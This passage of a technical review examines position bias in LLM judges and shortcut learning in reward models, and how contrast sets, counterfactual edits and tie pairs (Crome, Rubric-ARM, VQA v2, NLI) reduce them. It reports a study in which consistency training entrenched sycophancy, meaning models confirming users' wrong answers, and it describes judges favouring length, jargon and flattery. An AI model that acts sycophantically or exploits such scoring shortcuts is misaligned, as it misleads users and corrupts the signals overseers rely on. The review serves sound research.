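Order also matters in rubric scoring, where the judge reads one response and picks from a list of scores. Xu and colleagues rotated the score lists and found that some judges favour the first option and others the last. To test whether this changes which response wins, they scored four candidate responses per prompt, once by averaging over ten balanced orderings of the list and once with a fixed order. The top candidate changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. It changed on at least 21% of prompts even for GPT-OSS-120B, which chose each position almost equally often, so a small average bias can still decide which response wins when scores are close.

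When one prompt asked for scores on several criteria, the order of the criteria also affected the scores. In the most extreme case, moving a criterion to another place in the list shifted its average score by 0.80 on a five-point scale. Balancing the order of the score options does not remove this effect, so a developer who uses such scores as training labels has to shuffle both the score options and the criteria.

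Xu and colleagues also compared exact balancing with random orderings, using ten judgements per item for each. Both methods gave nearly the same agreement with human ratings. Three balanced orderings achieved about 70% of the gain from ten, while repeating one fixed order ten times achieved 8%. Agreement with humans improved mainly for judges that had been strongly biased. Telling the judge to ignore the order barely changed the bias. These results concern scoring, not training, but they suggest that a developer loses little by randomising the order when exact balance is inconvenient.

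### Does training on random order work?

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu et al., 2026) offers the most direct evidence from training. It presents Rubric-ARM, a system in which one model writes a rubric for a prompt and another, the judge, uses it to compare two responses. Both models first learn to imitate example rubrics and judgements, then improve through reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the judge receives the two responses in random order and is rewarded for matching the preference label.

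The researchers then tested several judges on the benchmark pairs in both their original and reversed order. On PPE-IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, a judge called RRM-7B (unrelated to Liu and colleagues' RRM) scored 29.6% in one order and 75.8% in the other, a gap of 46.2 points. Its average over the two orders was 53%, so it did little more than choose by position on these pairs. Rubric-ARM scored 71.8% and 71.0%. Across six benchmarks, the average gap was 22.1 points for RRM-7B and 1.3 for Rubric-ARM.

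The random order should not be credited with the whole difference, because RRM-7B also had different training and used no rubrics. Rubric-RM, an earlier system that also writes rubrics but was trained only by imitation, is a closer comparison. Its average gap was 2.5 points, so most of the stability was present without the reinforcement learning stage in which Rubric-ARM's judge was trained on shuffled pairs. That stage may account for the remaining 1.2 points, but Rubric-ARM is also more accurate, at 74.8% against 70.1% on the main benchmarks, and a judge with larger values of Δ flips less often even if its *b* is unchanged.

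Xu and colleagues write that shuffling greatly helps to reduce position bias, but they don't report a version of Rubric-ARM trained without it. Settling this would require training the same judge on the same pairs three times, once in a fixed order, once in random order, and once in both orders. Until then, the case for balancing during training rests more on the mathematics than on this comparison.

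The gap between the two accuracies also cannot reveal position bias if the benchmark splits winners evenly between the two slots. A judge that always picked the first response would then score 50% in both orders, and the gap would be zero. RRM-7B's large gap on PPE-IFEval shows that this benchmark can reveal the bias, so Rubric-ARM's small gap there is informative. A small gap is much less informative on a benchmark where no judge has a large one. Whitehouse and colleagues avoid this problem by checking whether the judge gives the correct verdict on each pair in both orders.

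Rubric-ARM also uses both orders when it trains a policy. For DPO, the researchers keep only pairs for which the judge picks the same response in both orders. For reinforcement learning, they compare a new response with a baseline response in both orders and give half a point for each win. A judge that always picked the first slot would give every response half a point, so the policy would learn nothing. This would waste computation, but it is safer than rewarding the wrong responses.

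### A judge can be stable and wrong

If one response is better, a judge that changes its preference when the order changes must be wrong in one of the two orders. A judge that flips on 53% of pairs is right only half the time on those pairs, so its accuracy over both orders can be at most 73.5%. For a judge that flips on 24%, the maximum is 88%. Consistency does not guarantee a minimum accuracy, though. Where the longer response wins 80% of pairs, a judge that always picks it is correct in both orders 80% of the time, so it earns a high reward even under the strictest of the three training controls.

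The danger is greater when a developer rewards agreement without checking it against labels. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied the more general practice of training a model to give similar outputs across related inputs or repeated samples. They fine-tuned open models to have a known fault, then applied seven consistency methods, none of which swapped the order of two responses, and measured whether the fault became more or less common.

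One fault was a shortcut that models learned from restaurant reviews in which mentioning "ambiance" went with particular scores. The test reversed that link. Five of the methods had the model produce its own training labels, for example by choosing its most confident answer or revising a draft. Across 173 runs, these methods reduced reliance on the shortcut half the time and increased it the other half, with average changes under four points. The other two methods trained a model to treat a prompt the same way with or without a misleading cue. Matching the written outputs lowered the error by 13.2 points on average, while matching internal activations raised it by 9.5 points, but neither result was statistically significant.

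So the title's warning does not apply to the shortcut Africa and Mani tested, which consistency training neither entrenched nor reliably removed. The clear case of entrenchment was sycophancy, which here means confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem. Only 25% of 174 runs reduced it. Africa and Mani explain that these models often gave sycophantic answers even to the clean prompts, so training them to match those answers reinforced the sycophancy. Training amplified it strongly in base models but hardly at all in instruction-tuned ones.

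An order-consistency reward without labels would have the same weakness, because a judge that relies on length or tone already picks the same response in both orders, so the reward would not correct that reliance.

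## Contrast sets and edited examples in language-understanding research

Swapping two responses doesn't change their text, so removing a shortcut based on the text requires examples whose content differs in a controlled way. Researchers in visual question answering and natural language inference developed ways to build such examples, mostly between 2015 and 2021. The accuracies in this section show how changing the data changed what a model learned, but nearly all of them come from models that are now obsolete, so they are weak evidence of what current models can do.

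### One question, two images

In visual question answering, a model answers questions about images. In the original VQA dataset, "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" scored 87%. Annotators saw the image while writing their questions, so they rarely asked about things that weren't in it.

*Yin and Yang* (2015) used yes/no questions about clip-art scenes and paired nearly every scene with a closely related one that had the opposite answer. Goyal, Khot and colleagues extended the idea to photographs and all kinds of question in *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016). They showed workers a question, its answer and the 24 images most similar to the original, and asked them to pick one where the question still made sense but the answer was different. Ten other workers then answered the question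 for the new image. The resulting dataset, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million image–question pairs.

The answers have to balance within each question, just as swap augmentation balances position within each prompt. Questions beginning "Is there a clock" had the answer "yes" 98% of the time, while those beginning "Is the man standing" had the answer "no" 69% of the time. A model could therefore learn to guess the answer from the opening words, even if "yes" and "no" were equally common across the whole dataset.

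A model that reads only the question must give the same answer for both images in a pair, so it gets at most one of them right. *Graph-Structured Representations for Visual Question Answering* (2016) notes that such guessing scores about 50% per scene on the clip-art pairs, but 0% if both answers in a pair must be right. A judge that always picks the first response gets the same two scores when each pair of responses is shown in both orders.

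Goyal and colleagues found that the accuracy of a question-only model trained on the old data fell from 48% on that data to 41% on VQA v2. The best model that also used the image fell from 60% to 54%, and recovered to 56% when they retrained it on a similar amount of balanced data. Retraining another model raised the share of pairs with both answers right from 13.5% to 17.7%, but the retrained model still gave the same answer to both images in 49% of pairs, down from 60%.

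Some of the imbalance also remained in the data. For 22% of the original questions, workers could not find a suitable second image (few photographs show a banana that isn't yellow), and for about 9% the most common answer was the same for both images. Always answering "yes" still scored 61% on the yes/no questions in the new test set.

### Labels that leak from one sentence

Natural language inference had a similar problem. To build SNLI, workers read a premise and wrote three hypotheses: one that had to be true, one that might be true and one that had to be false. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs of the hypothesis alone. It scored 67% on SNLI, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied premises,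 it scored about 53%, compared with 35% for the most common label.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets with a neural classifier. On six of them, the classifier did better than always choosing the most common label, and on one of those six it reached 87%, above the best published result of 81%. It did not beat that baseline on the other four, but Feng and colleagues showed that this does not prove those datasets are free of shortcuts.

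The leaks came from workers' writing habits. Gururangan and colleagues found that contradictions often contained "nobody" or "sleeping", that entailed hypotheses used general words such as "animal" and "outdoors", and that neutral ones tended to add a reason or purpose. Several of these habits match the example in the workers' instructions, which paired a premise about two dogs running through a field with an entailed hypothesis about animals outdoors and a neutral one about puppies running to catch a stick. Length also predicted the label: half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens were neutral, and a similar share of those with five or fewer were entailed. Preference data can have the same problem when someone writes a response knowing that it is supposed to lose.

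The risk remains when a language model writes the examples. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers could also predict labels from hypotheses written by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, which suggests that the models' hypotheses contain similar patterns.

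One remedy is to delete the examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets right, which is related to adversarial filtering, but Gururangan and colleagues warn that this can create a new shortcut. If a developer deletes every contradiction containing "no", the word then appears mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, and a model can learn to rule out contradiction whenever it sees "no". They recommend balancing such words across the labels instead.

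### Contrast sets as tests

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed editing test examples by hand. Take a test example *x*, called the pivot, a distance *d* between inputs, and a small number ε. The local decision boundary around *x* is the set of inputs near it with their correct labels:

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}.

A contrast set C(x) is any sample from this set, usually chosen so that the new label y′ differs from the pivot's label *y*. A model has contrast consistency on C(x) if it labels every member correctly, and the reported scores also require it to label the pivot correctly. In practice, experts in each dataset, often its creators, judged which edits were small instead of computing *d*.

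In one example from a dataset about the order of events, the original sentence says that an officer "followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut", so the picking came first. Changing "once" to "before" reverses the order. A model that orders events by where they appear in the sentence puts "followed" first in both versions, which is wrong for the original and right for the edit. Its accuracy on this pair is 50% and its consistency is zero.

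The researchers built contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a strong model of the time on each. Scores fell on all ten, by 5 to 26 points. The table shows results for six of the datasets.

| Task (dataset) | Original test | Edited examples | Whole set right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? (IMDb) | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| Does an argument support a claim? (PERSPECTRUM) | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% |
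| Yes/no questions about a paragraph (BoolQ) | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| Which event came first? (MATRES) | 73.2% | 63.3% | 40.6% |
| Is a sentence true of two photographs? (NLVR2) | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |
| What does a prepositional phrase modify? (UD English) | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% |

Some rows cannot be compared on the last column, because larger sets are harder to get entirely right. BoolQ has nearly five edits per set, while the review, argument and preposition datasets have one.

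With one edit per set, comparing a model's accuracy on each version with how often it gets both right can help show whether it is ignoring the edit. If the review model's successes on the original and the edit were independent, it would get both right about 0.938 × 0.842 = 79% of the time, and the actual figure is 78%. In the preposition task, a parser decides, for example, whether "with forks" in "We ate spaghetti with forks" modifies "ate" or "spaghetti". Here independence predicts 30%, and the actual figure is 17%. If the parser scored 64.7% on the same sentences before editing, it was right on exactly one version in about three quarters of the pairs. A parser that ignored the edited words and kept its usual choice would produce that pattern, and Gardner and colleagues reach the same diagnosis.

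The researchers tested themselves on four of the datasets, with different people writing and answering the examples. Their scores fell by only 0.4 to 6.8 points, which suggests that the edits were not simply harder to read. A contrast set can still only reveal failures, since a model that passes may fail on a nearby edit that nobody wrote.

### Training on edited examples

Gardner and colleagues kept their edits out of the training data because a model trained on similar edits might learn new simple rules from them. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had collected edits specifically for training. They asked crowd workers to rewrite film reviews to reverse their sentiment while keeping the text coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes.

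The ban on unnecessary changes removes the shortcut without anyone having to identify it first. Suppose "horror" appears in 300 negative reviews and 100 positive ones. Sentiment doesn't depend on the genre, so the workers leave the word in place. Their rewrites add 300 positive and 100 negative reviews containing "horror". In the combined data, the word appears in 400 reviews with each label, so it no longer predicts sentiment.

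The training set contained 1,707 original reviews and one revision of each. The table compares a linear classifier that uses weighted word counts with BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018. Both models were tested on original and revised reviews.

| Training data | Linear: original | Linear: revised | BERT: original | BERT: revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 original reviews | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
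| 1,707 revised reviews | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| Both together | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| About 3,400 original reviews | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

The revised reviews are no better than the originals as training data when used alone. In the example above, "horror" predicts a positive review in the revised set as strongly as it predicts a negative one in the original set. The linear classifier has good accuracy on both kinds of review only when it is trained on the combined data. BERT had much less room to improve, since its accuracy fell only five points on the revised reviews when it was trained on the originals alone.

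For natural language inference, workers rewrote either the premise or the hypothesis to fit each of the other two labels. This produced 6,664 revised training pairs, for a total of about 8,300 with the originals. When a worker changes only the premise, the same hypothesis appears with several labels, so the hypothesis alone cannot identify the right one. A hypothesis-only classifier scored 60% on the original test set after training on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, but only 44% after training on the combined original and revised pairs. Trained on just the revised pairs, it scored 32%, below the 35% for always choosing the most common label.

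BERT trained on the mixture of ordinary and edited pairs was right on 65% of the test pairs with revised premises, compared with 45% after training on the same number of ordinary pairs. Training on 500,000 ordinary pairs, sixty times as many, raised the 45% only to 54%. On pairs with revised hypotheses, however, the 500,000 ordinary pairs gave better results than the mixture, 74% compared with 70%.

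These tests favour the edited data, because the same procedure produced the revised training and test examples. A model may have learned how the workers edit, and BERT could tell original reviews from revised ones 77% of the time. Text from other sources makes a fairer test. BERT trained on a mix of original and revised reviews scored about five points higher on Amazon reviews, and about four points higher on Yelp reviews and tweets, than BERT trained on an equal number of originals.

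### The dispute over whether it generalises

The gains did not carry over to natural language inference. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, on 8,300 mixed original and edited pairs and, separately, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. The two models did about equally well on MultiNLI. The model trained on the mixed pairs did beat one trained on only the 1,700 originals, so edits helped when added to existing data. But writing an edit takes about as long as writing a new example, so Huang and colleagues saw no obvious value in collecting edits as training data.

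Lower variety may explain part of this. An edited pair repeats most of its original's words, and the mixture contained about 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the same number of ordinary pairs. The mixture also increased reliance on one shortcut. The model trained on edits did worse than the models trained on either ordinary set when the harmless phrase "and false is not true" was added to the end of test hypotheses.

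Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, blame edits that cover too few of the features that matter. Suppose a premise describes two children eating pizza, and the hypothesis says that two children are eating. A worker can make the hypothesis false by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every worker changes the verb, the number appears equally often with each label, like the word "horror" in the reviews, and the model learns to ignore it even though numbers matter.

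One analysis uses a linear model with three groups of features: core features that the editors change, core features that they leave alone, and surface features. Each group starts out correlated with the label. The edits move the first group to values typical of the new label, while the other two keep values typical of the old one. In the combined original and edited data, neither unchanged group correlates with the label, so the best linear model gives both zero weight and loses part of the intended relation along with the shortcut.

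Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much of the core signal the edits cover. Joshi and He assume unit variances, surface features as informative as all the core features together, and a test set in which the surface features are random. They prove that editing does more harm than good when the edited features' share of the core signal, *m* (measured by squared length), is below about 0.77. If the edits move features exactly to the other label's average, a direct calculation gives an error of (1 − m) / (2(1 + m)) with edits and 1/6 without, which puts the threshold at 0.5.

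Their experiments show the same pattern. They sorted the edits by type and trained RoBERTa on 1,400 examples at a time. A model trained on edits that only inserted words scored 79% on new edits of that type but 55% on edits that changed a negation. A model trained on ordinary SNLI examples scored 69% on those negation edits. Broad edits that replaced whole phrases transferred better. With the number of examples fixed, mixing more types of edit raised accuracy on MultiNLI.

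Edits can also strengthen a shortcut. Inserting "not" is a quick way to make a true hypothesis false, and negation words were even more strongly associated with contradiction in the edited data than in ordinary SNLI. On MultiNLI examples that contain a negation word but no contradiction, the model trained on edits scored 56%, compared with 63% for the model trained on ordinary data.

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) defend the method in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, which was written at the same time as Huang and colleagues' work and not in response to it. They explain that when a model measures a core feature noisily, it also gives weight to a surface feature correlated with it. Editing the core feature while leaving the rest of the text alone breaks the link between the two, so the surface feature no longer helps, however noisy the measurement.

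To test whether workers had edited the core features, the researchers replaced words in the training reviews with random ones. Replacing the words that workers had edited lowered a linear classifier's accuracy by about 11 points on film reviews and 29 on Yelp reviews. Replacing all the other words lowered it by about 10 points on film reviews but raised it by 1.5 on Yelp. The edited words therefore accounted for most of the accuracy that transferred to another source, even though there were fewer of them. Human edits also worked better than the automatic rewriting methods of the time. BERT scored 83% on Amazon reviews with human edits and at most 78% with automatic ones.

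This is good evidence that workers edited words that matter, but it does not show that they edited all of them, so it does not answer Joshi and He's objection. It also doesn't compare the cost of edits with that of new inference examples. The difference between the tasks probably explains much of the disagreement. A film review usually expresses its sentiment in many places, so a worker has to change several of them, whereas changing one word can flip an inference label and leave every other relevant word untouched. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) had a language model make larger and more varied changes to reviews, and in some settings these worked better as training data than minimal human edits.

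Whether edits help also depends on the amount of data and the strength of the model. Joshi and He found that edits helped on MultiNLI only with fewer than about 2,000 training examples. With the full training set, BERT was about as accurate when trained on edited data as on ordinary data (60.2% against 59.7%), but RoBERTa was less accurate (70.0% against 73.8%). A better pretrained model may already have learned what the edits would teach.

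### When small edits remove a correlation

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) ask how often an edit should change the label. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature predicts the label, so with two labels, p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature xᵢ. Even the link between "amazing" and positive reviews is then a shortcut, because "amazing" can also appear in a negative or sarcastic sentence. This definition is stricter than most preference data require, since a visible arithmetic error is a good reason to reject a response.

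They model a biased writer as someone who discards a fraction *r* of the examples in which a given word appears with the "wrong" label. The word then appears with the favoured label with probability 1 / (2 − r), or 52.6% for r = 0.1. A bias this small would almost never be detectable in a hundred examples containing the word, but in ten thousand, the favoured label's share would be more than five standard errors from 50%. Here too, more data from the same writers does not reduce the bias.

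How edits affect bias in a dataset depends mainly on their sensitivity *s*, the probability that an edit changes the label when a given word is present. Assuming that features and edits are independent, Gardner and colleagues prove that editing biased data gives unbiased examples in only two cases, when *s* = ½ or when every edit adds or removes the word. The second is impractical, so they advise changing the label in about half of the edits.

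The proof concerns the edited examples by themselves, so it only seems to conflict with the film reviews, where every edit changed the label. Suppose a word appears with a positive label in 75% of the originals, and the edits leave it in place.

| Share of edits that change the label | Positive, edited examples only | Positive, originals and edits combined |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 62.5% |
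| 100% | 25% | 50% |

Half of the edits should change the label if the edited examples replace the originals, but every edit should change it if a developer trains on each original together with one edit. The 25% in the last row is also why classifiers trained only on revised reviews did so badly on the originals.

Real edits roughly follow the rule. In the contrast sets for BoolQ, the median sensitivity was 0.43, and almost no word in the edited questions still had a statistically detectable correlation with the answer. For film reviews, the sensitivity was 1, and the edited reviews showed no clear improvement. Gardner and colleagues caution that human edits never fully meet the independence assumption, so they treat the rule as a guideline. For instance, if workers usually insert "not" when they change a label, their edits add a correlation whatever the average sensitivity.

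### Evidence from newer tools

Language models have since made it easier to find suspect features and edit them out. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose surface patterns as short programs, such as a check for "never" in the hypothesis, and kept the patterns that predicted a label in two separate samples. They then had GPT-4o rewrite examples to remove a pattern while preserving their meaning, and checked whether a trained classifier's prediction changed. Because these edits keep the label fixed, they test whether a model relies on an irrelevant feature. Most contrast-set edits instead test whether a model responds to a feature that should affect its prediction.

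Among classifiers trained on MultiNLI, BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns tested and RoBERTa on six. These models therefore still pick up the negation and word-overlap shortcuts reported in earlier work, and the difference between them confirms that a model does not always use a correlation in its training data. On sentiment, the method found no pattern that the classifiers relied on. Retraining with data balanced on the confirmed patterns raised accuracy by up to 12.6 points on HANS, a test designed so that the word-overlap shortcut fails.

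BERT and RoBERTa are tiny by current standards, so these results cannot show whether large language models still depend on the same cues or whether training on edited examples would help them. The results for linear classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa suggest smaller gains for stronger models, but all of these models were learning tasks with fixed labels from a few thousand examples. Ravuru and Srivastava also found surface correlations in RewardBench 2, a preference dataset for testing reward models. Finding out whether a reward model uses these cues requires editing the responses.

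## Editing responses to teach a reward model what matters

A reward model should change its score when an edit changes a core feature of a response, but not when the edit changes only a surface feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of surface edits for the question "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?" The table adapts one of them and adds a core edit.

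| Version | Answer | What the score should do |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Exercise gives you a healthier heart, stronger bones and a better mood. | |
| Surface edit | The benefits are: 1) a healthier heart, 2) stronger bones, 3) a better mood. | Stay the same |
| Core edit | Exercise gives you a healthier heart, weaker bones and a better mood. | Fall |

In the linear model used earlier, each pair changes the weights in proportion to the difference between its two responses. A clean core edit leaves every surface feature unchanged, so it does not directly change the surface weights. It can still help indirectly if a surface feature has been serving as a proxy for a core feature that the model detects poorly.

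Core edits don't help if the annotators like longer answers. Suppose their choices follow the weights in the first row of the earlier table, 0.067 for the core feature and 0.027 for the surface feature. Even if they label a million core edits, the surface weight stays at 0.027. Adding one surface edit labeled a tie for every original pair, each changing the surface feature by one unit, lowers the surface weight to 0.011.

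### How Crome builds its pairs

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes Crome, a system that combines core edits with ties. Crome starts from UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 60,000 preference pairs, and uses the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash to edit the responses.

For each prompt, the oracle reads the two answers, names five attributes that a good answer needs, and weights them by importance. For a prompt that asked for a table of two causes of global warming, the oracle chose accuracy (0.3), completeness (0.25), clarity (0.2), format (0.15) and conciseness (0.1). It then listed things that raise or lower each attribute, such as explaining how greenhouse gases trap heat.

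Next, the oracle rewrites the losing answer to improve one attribute at a time and the winning answer to worsen one at a time. It is instructed to leave everything else unchanged. When each rewrite is compared with its original, the better version should win. To make the global warming answer less accurate, for example, the oracle changes it so that greenhouse gases "make the sky brighter" instead of trapping heat.

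Srivastava and colleagues create ties by attaching two answers, original or edited, to an unrelated prompt. Neither answers the new prompt, so neither should score higher. They call these pairs irrelevant query neutrals.

This produces about ten core edits and one tie for each original pair. A language model checks the edits, and a baseline reward model trained only on the original data then filters out pairs that would teach little. A core edit stays if the baseline gives the right answer a probability below 80%, and a tie stays if the baseline gives either answer a probability above 70%. The final training set is about 3.5 times the size of the original.

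The reward model then minimises

−Σ log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)) − (λ/2) Σ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)].

The first sum covers the original pairs and the core edits, and the second covers the ties. Δ is the gap between the two scores, and the researchers set λ to 1. The loss for a tie is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 1.13 when they differ by 2. The formula printed in the paper has an extra minus sign before the tie term, which would reward large gaps, but the text makes clear that the aim is a gap near zero.

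### What Crome gains

RewardBench tests whether a reward model ranks the better of two responses higher. The table gives accuracies for models built on Gemma-2-9B. The comparison system is Liu and colleagues' RRM, which adds responses from other prompts to the training data.

| Category | Reads both responses: baseline | RRM | Crome | Scores each separately: baseline | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
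| Chat | 97.9% | 97.1% | 97.5% | 97.3% | 97.2% | 96.3% |
| Chat-Hard | 63.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% | 58.9% | 69.2% | 65.8% |
| Safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% | 69.3% | 73.1% | 84.1% |
| Reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% | 91.2% | 94.4% | 95.7% |
| Average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |

Crome beat RRM on safety and reasoning with all three base models in both formats, but it did worse on Chat in five of the six combinations and on Chat-Hard in three. The gains are therefore real but concentrated in areas where the oracle probably had much more knowledge than the model it was helping to train.

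A test with a weaker oracle supports that reading. When Gemma-3-27B-IT did the editing, Crome's lead over RRM fell from 5.3 points to 2.6 on RewardBench. On reWordBench, which alters RewardBench examples in ways meant to preserve their meaning, the lead fell from 8.0 points to 3.2. Srivastava and colleagues take the remaining lead as a sign that the method matters more than the oracle's knowledge, but more than half of the lead disappeared on both benchmarks with the weaker oracle.

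With Gemini as the oracle, the pairwise version of Crome scored 72.7% on reWordBench, compared with 64.7% for RRM and 60.0% for the baseline. Part of this lead comes from Crome's higher accuracy on the unaltered examples. From those examples to reWordBench, Crome's accuracy dropped by 19.8% and RRM's by 21.5%, so the difference in robustness is small. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, Crome was slightly less accurate (74.0%, against 75.2% for RRM and 74.6% for the baseline). A model that stops using a shortcut should lose a little accuracy on data where the shortcut still works.

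The researchers also tested best-of-N selection, in which a policy writes N responses and the reward model picks one. With four candidates per prompt, GPT-4 preferred Crome's pick in 28% of cases and RRM's in 14%, and called the rest ties. With 32 candidates, the figures were 45% and 22%. The margin grew because there were fewer ties, but the ratio stayed at about two to one.

Safety results were weaker. On harmful prompts, attacks succeeded 39.4% of the time when Crome picked from 32 candidates, compared with 41.7% for RRM and 42.1% for the baseline. Crome's rate was 32.2% with two candidates, so choosing from more candidates made the policy's answers less safe even with Crome, though the decline was a little slower.

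### Does Crome need to know the surface features?

Srivastava and colleagues state that their method, Crome, works without knowledge of surface features, and nobody gives the oracle a list of shortcuts. In the pairwise format with Gemma-2-9B, Crome came out ahead on 21 of 23 kinds of reWordBench alteration without training on any of them. The researchers also claim that core edits alone are mostly sufficient.

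Their own ablation counts against the second claim. They trained one version on core edits without ties, and others that added ties of different kinds:

- the same two answers under an unrelated prompt;
- an answer and its paraphrase;
- the winner and a version of the loser rewritten to match the winner's content but keep its own style.

Every version with ties did better than the one without, as the linear model predicts, since core edits put no direct pressure on surface weights. Unrelated prompts gave the best RewardBench score, and matched content gave the best reWordBench score. The researchers did not train a version on ties alone, so the ablation doesn't show how much the core edits contribute.

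The theory behind Crome has a related gap. Srivastava and colleagues prove that a sparse linear regression on edited pairs can recover the true reward, with an error that depends only weakly on the number of surface features. They assume in the proof that changing a core feature never changes a surface one, but they say elsewhere that edits often change surface features too, and give this as a reason for adding the ties.

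Training on the ties may also remove only part of a bias. In the researchers' example, a model that has learned to like bullet points learns from the ties to reward them only when the answer is relevant. It could fit all these ties and still prefer bullet points among relevant answers, which are the ones that matter in practice.

Crome can do without a list of surface features only if its list of core ones is trustworthy, because the oracle's list of attributes is also a judgement about which features are on the surface. The oracle listed format and conciseness as qualities of the global warming answer. Format is a core feature there because the user asked for a table, but an oracle that wrongly favoured tables on other prompts would produce edits that teach a formatting shortcut. The abstract of the conference version of *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* is worded more carefully,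 referring to rubrics that "the oracle deems to be" causally relevant.

### Measuring and correcting five named biases

Bharadwaj and colleagues study five surface features: length, structure (such as numbered lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones).

For each feature they used 100 questions. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to add the feature, and then rewrote that version to remove it again. The test compares the second text with the third, so that both have passed through a rewrite and neither stands out for that reason. The researchers then calculated two rates over the N pairs:

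skew = (1/N) Σ 1[r(x, biased) > r(x, plain)]

miscalibration = (1/N) Σ 1[the model's choice differs from the human majority's].

Here 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Three people voted on each pair. The two rates can differ. For example, if people and the model each choose the biased version in half the pairs, but never in the same ones, their skews match exactly and the miscalibration is 100%.

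Four reward models trained on the Skywork collection disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average. They preferred the longer answer 60% of the time, compared with 34% for people, and the answer with more jargon 48% of the time, compared with 21% for people. Three judges from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) chose the sycophantic answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half.

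The training data partly explain this. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, a response with a list-like structure beat one without it 65.5% of the time, and a response with jargon beat one without it 54.4% of the time. The imbalance for jargon is small, so its strong influence on the models is surprising.

To correct a reward model's bias toward a feature, the researchers took training pairs in which neither response had that feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response. They left the preferred response and the preference label unchanged. They then fine-tuned the existing reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature. For structure and jargon, they also included 250 ordinary examples. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

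| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Average miscalibration fell to 32.5%, and the average gap between model and human skew fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. RewardBench scores hardly changed. Training against length, jargon and vagueness together gave similar improvements but lowered RewardBench scores by about 0.9%.

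Only the improvements on vagueness and jargon are statistically clear. Bharadwaj and colleagues explain the rise on structure and sycophancy as overcorrection, because the reward models had favoured these features no more than people did. Overcorrection is likely with this design because the added feature always appears in the rejected response, which trains the model to penalise the feature, whereas ties would train the model to ignore it. A developer who uses such pairs therefore needs to measure the human preference for the feature first and stop training when the model's preference matches it.

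The human votes may also be too noisy to show an improvement on some features. The researchers' agreement score counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as ⅔, so three people choosing at random between two answers would average 75%. Agreement was 72% for length and 74% for sycophancy, compared with 86% for vagueness. Some voters may have chosen "Tie", which would lower the score, but majority votes with so little agreement are still a poor standard for judging a model.

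Another problem with the structure result is that the appendix lists the sycophancy prompt, which tells GPT-4o to remove agreeable language, as the prompt for removing structure. This may be a copying error, but if the researchers did use that prompt, many of the "plain" answers may still have been lists.

### Audited pairs for small judges

A judge that rates one response at a time has to learn what separates a passing response from a failing one. Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* that ordinary labels make this hard, because a passing response to one query and a failing response to another differ in many ways at once.

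Their method starts with a labelled response. DeepSeek-V3.2 writes a second response to the same query, intended to get the opposite label. DeepSeek-R1 then compares the two responses in both orders, and the pair enters the training data only if both verdicts agree with the original label. Otherwise DeepSeek-V3.2 tries again, up to a fixed number of times, and the researchers drop the item if every attempt fails. Judging by the counts of training examples, between 85% (correctness) and 99% (sounding like AI) of items eventually produced an accepted pair.

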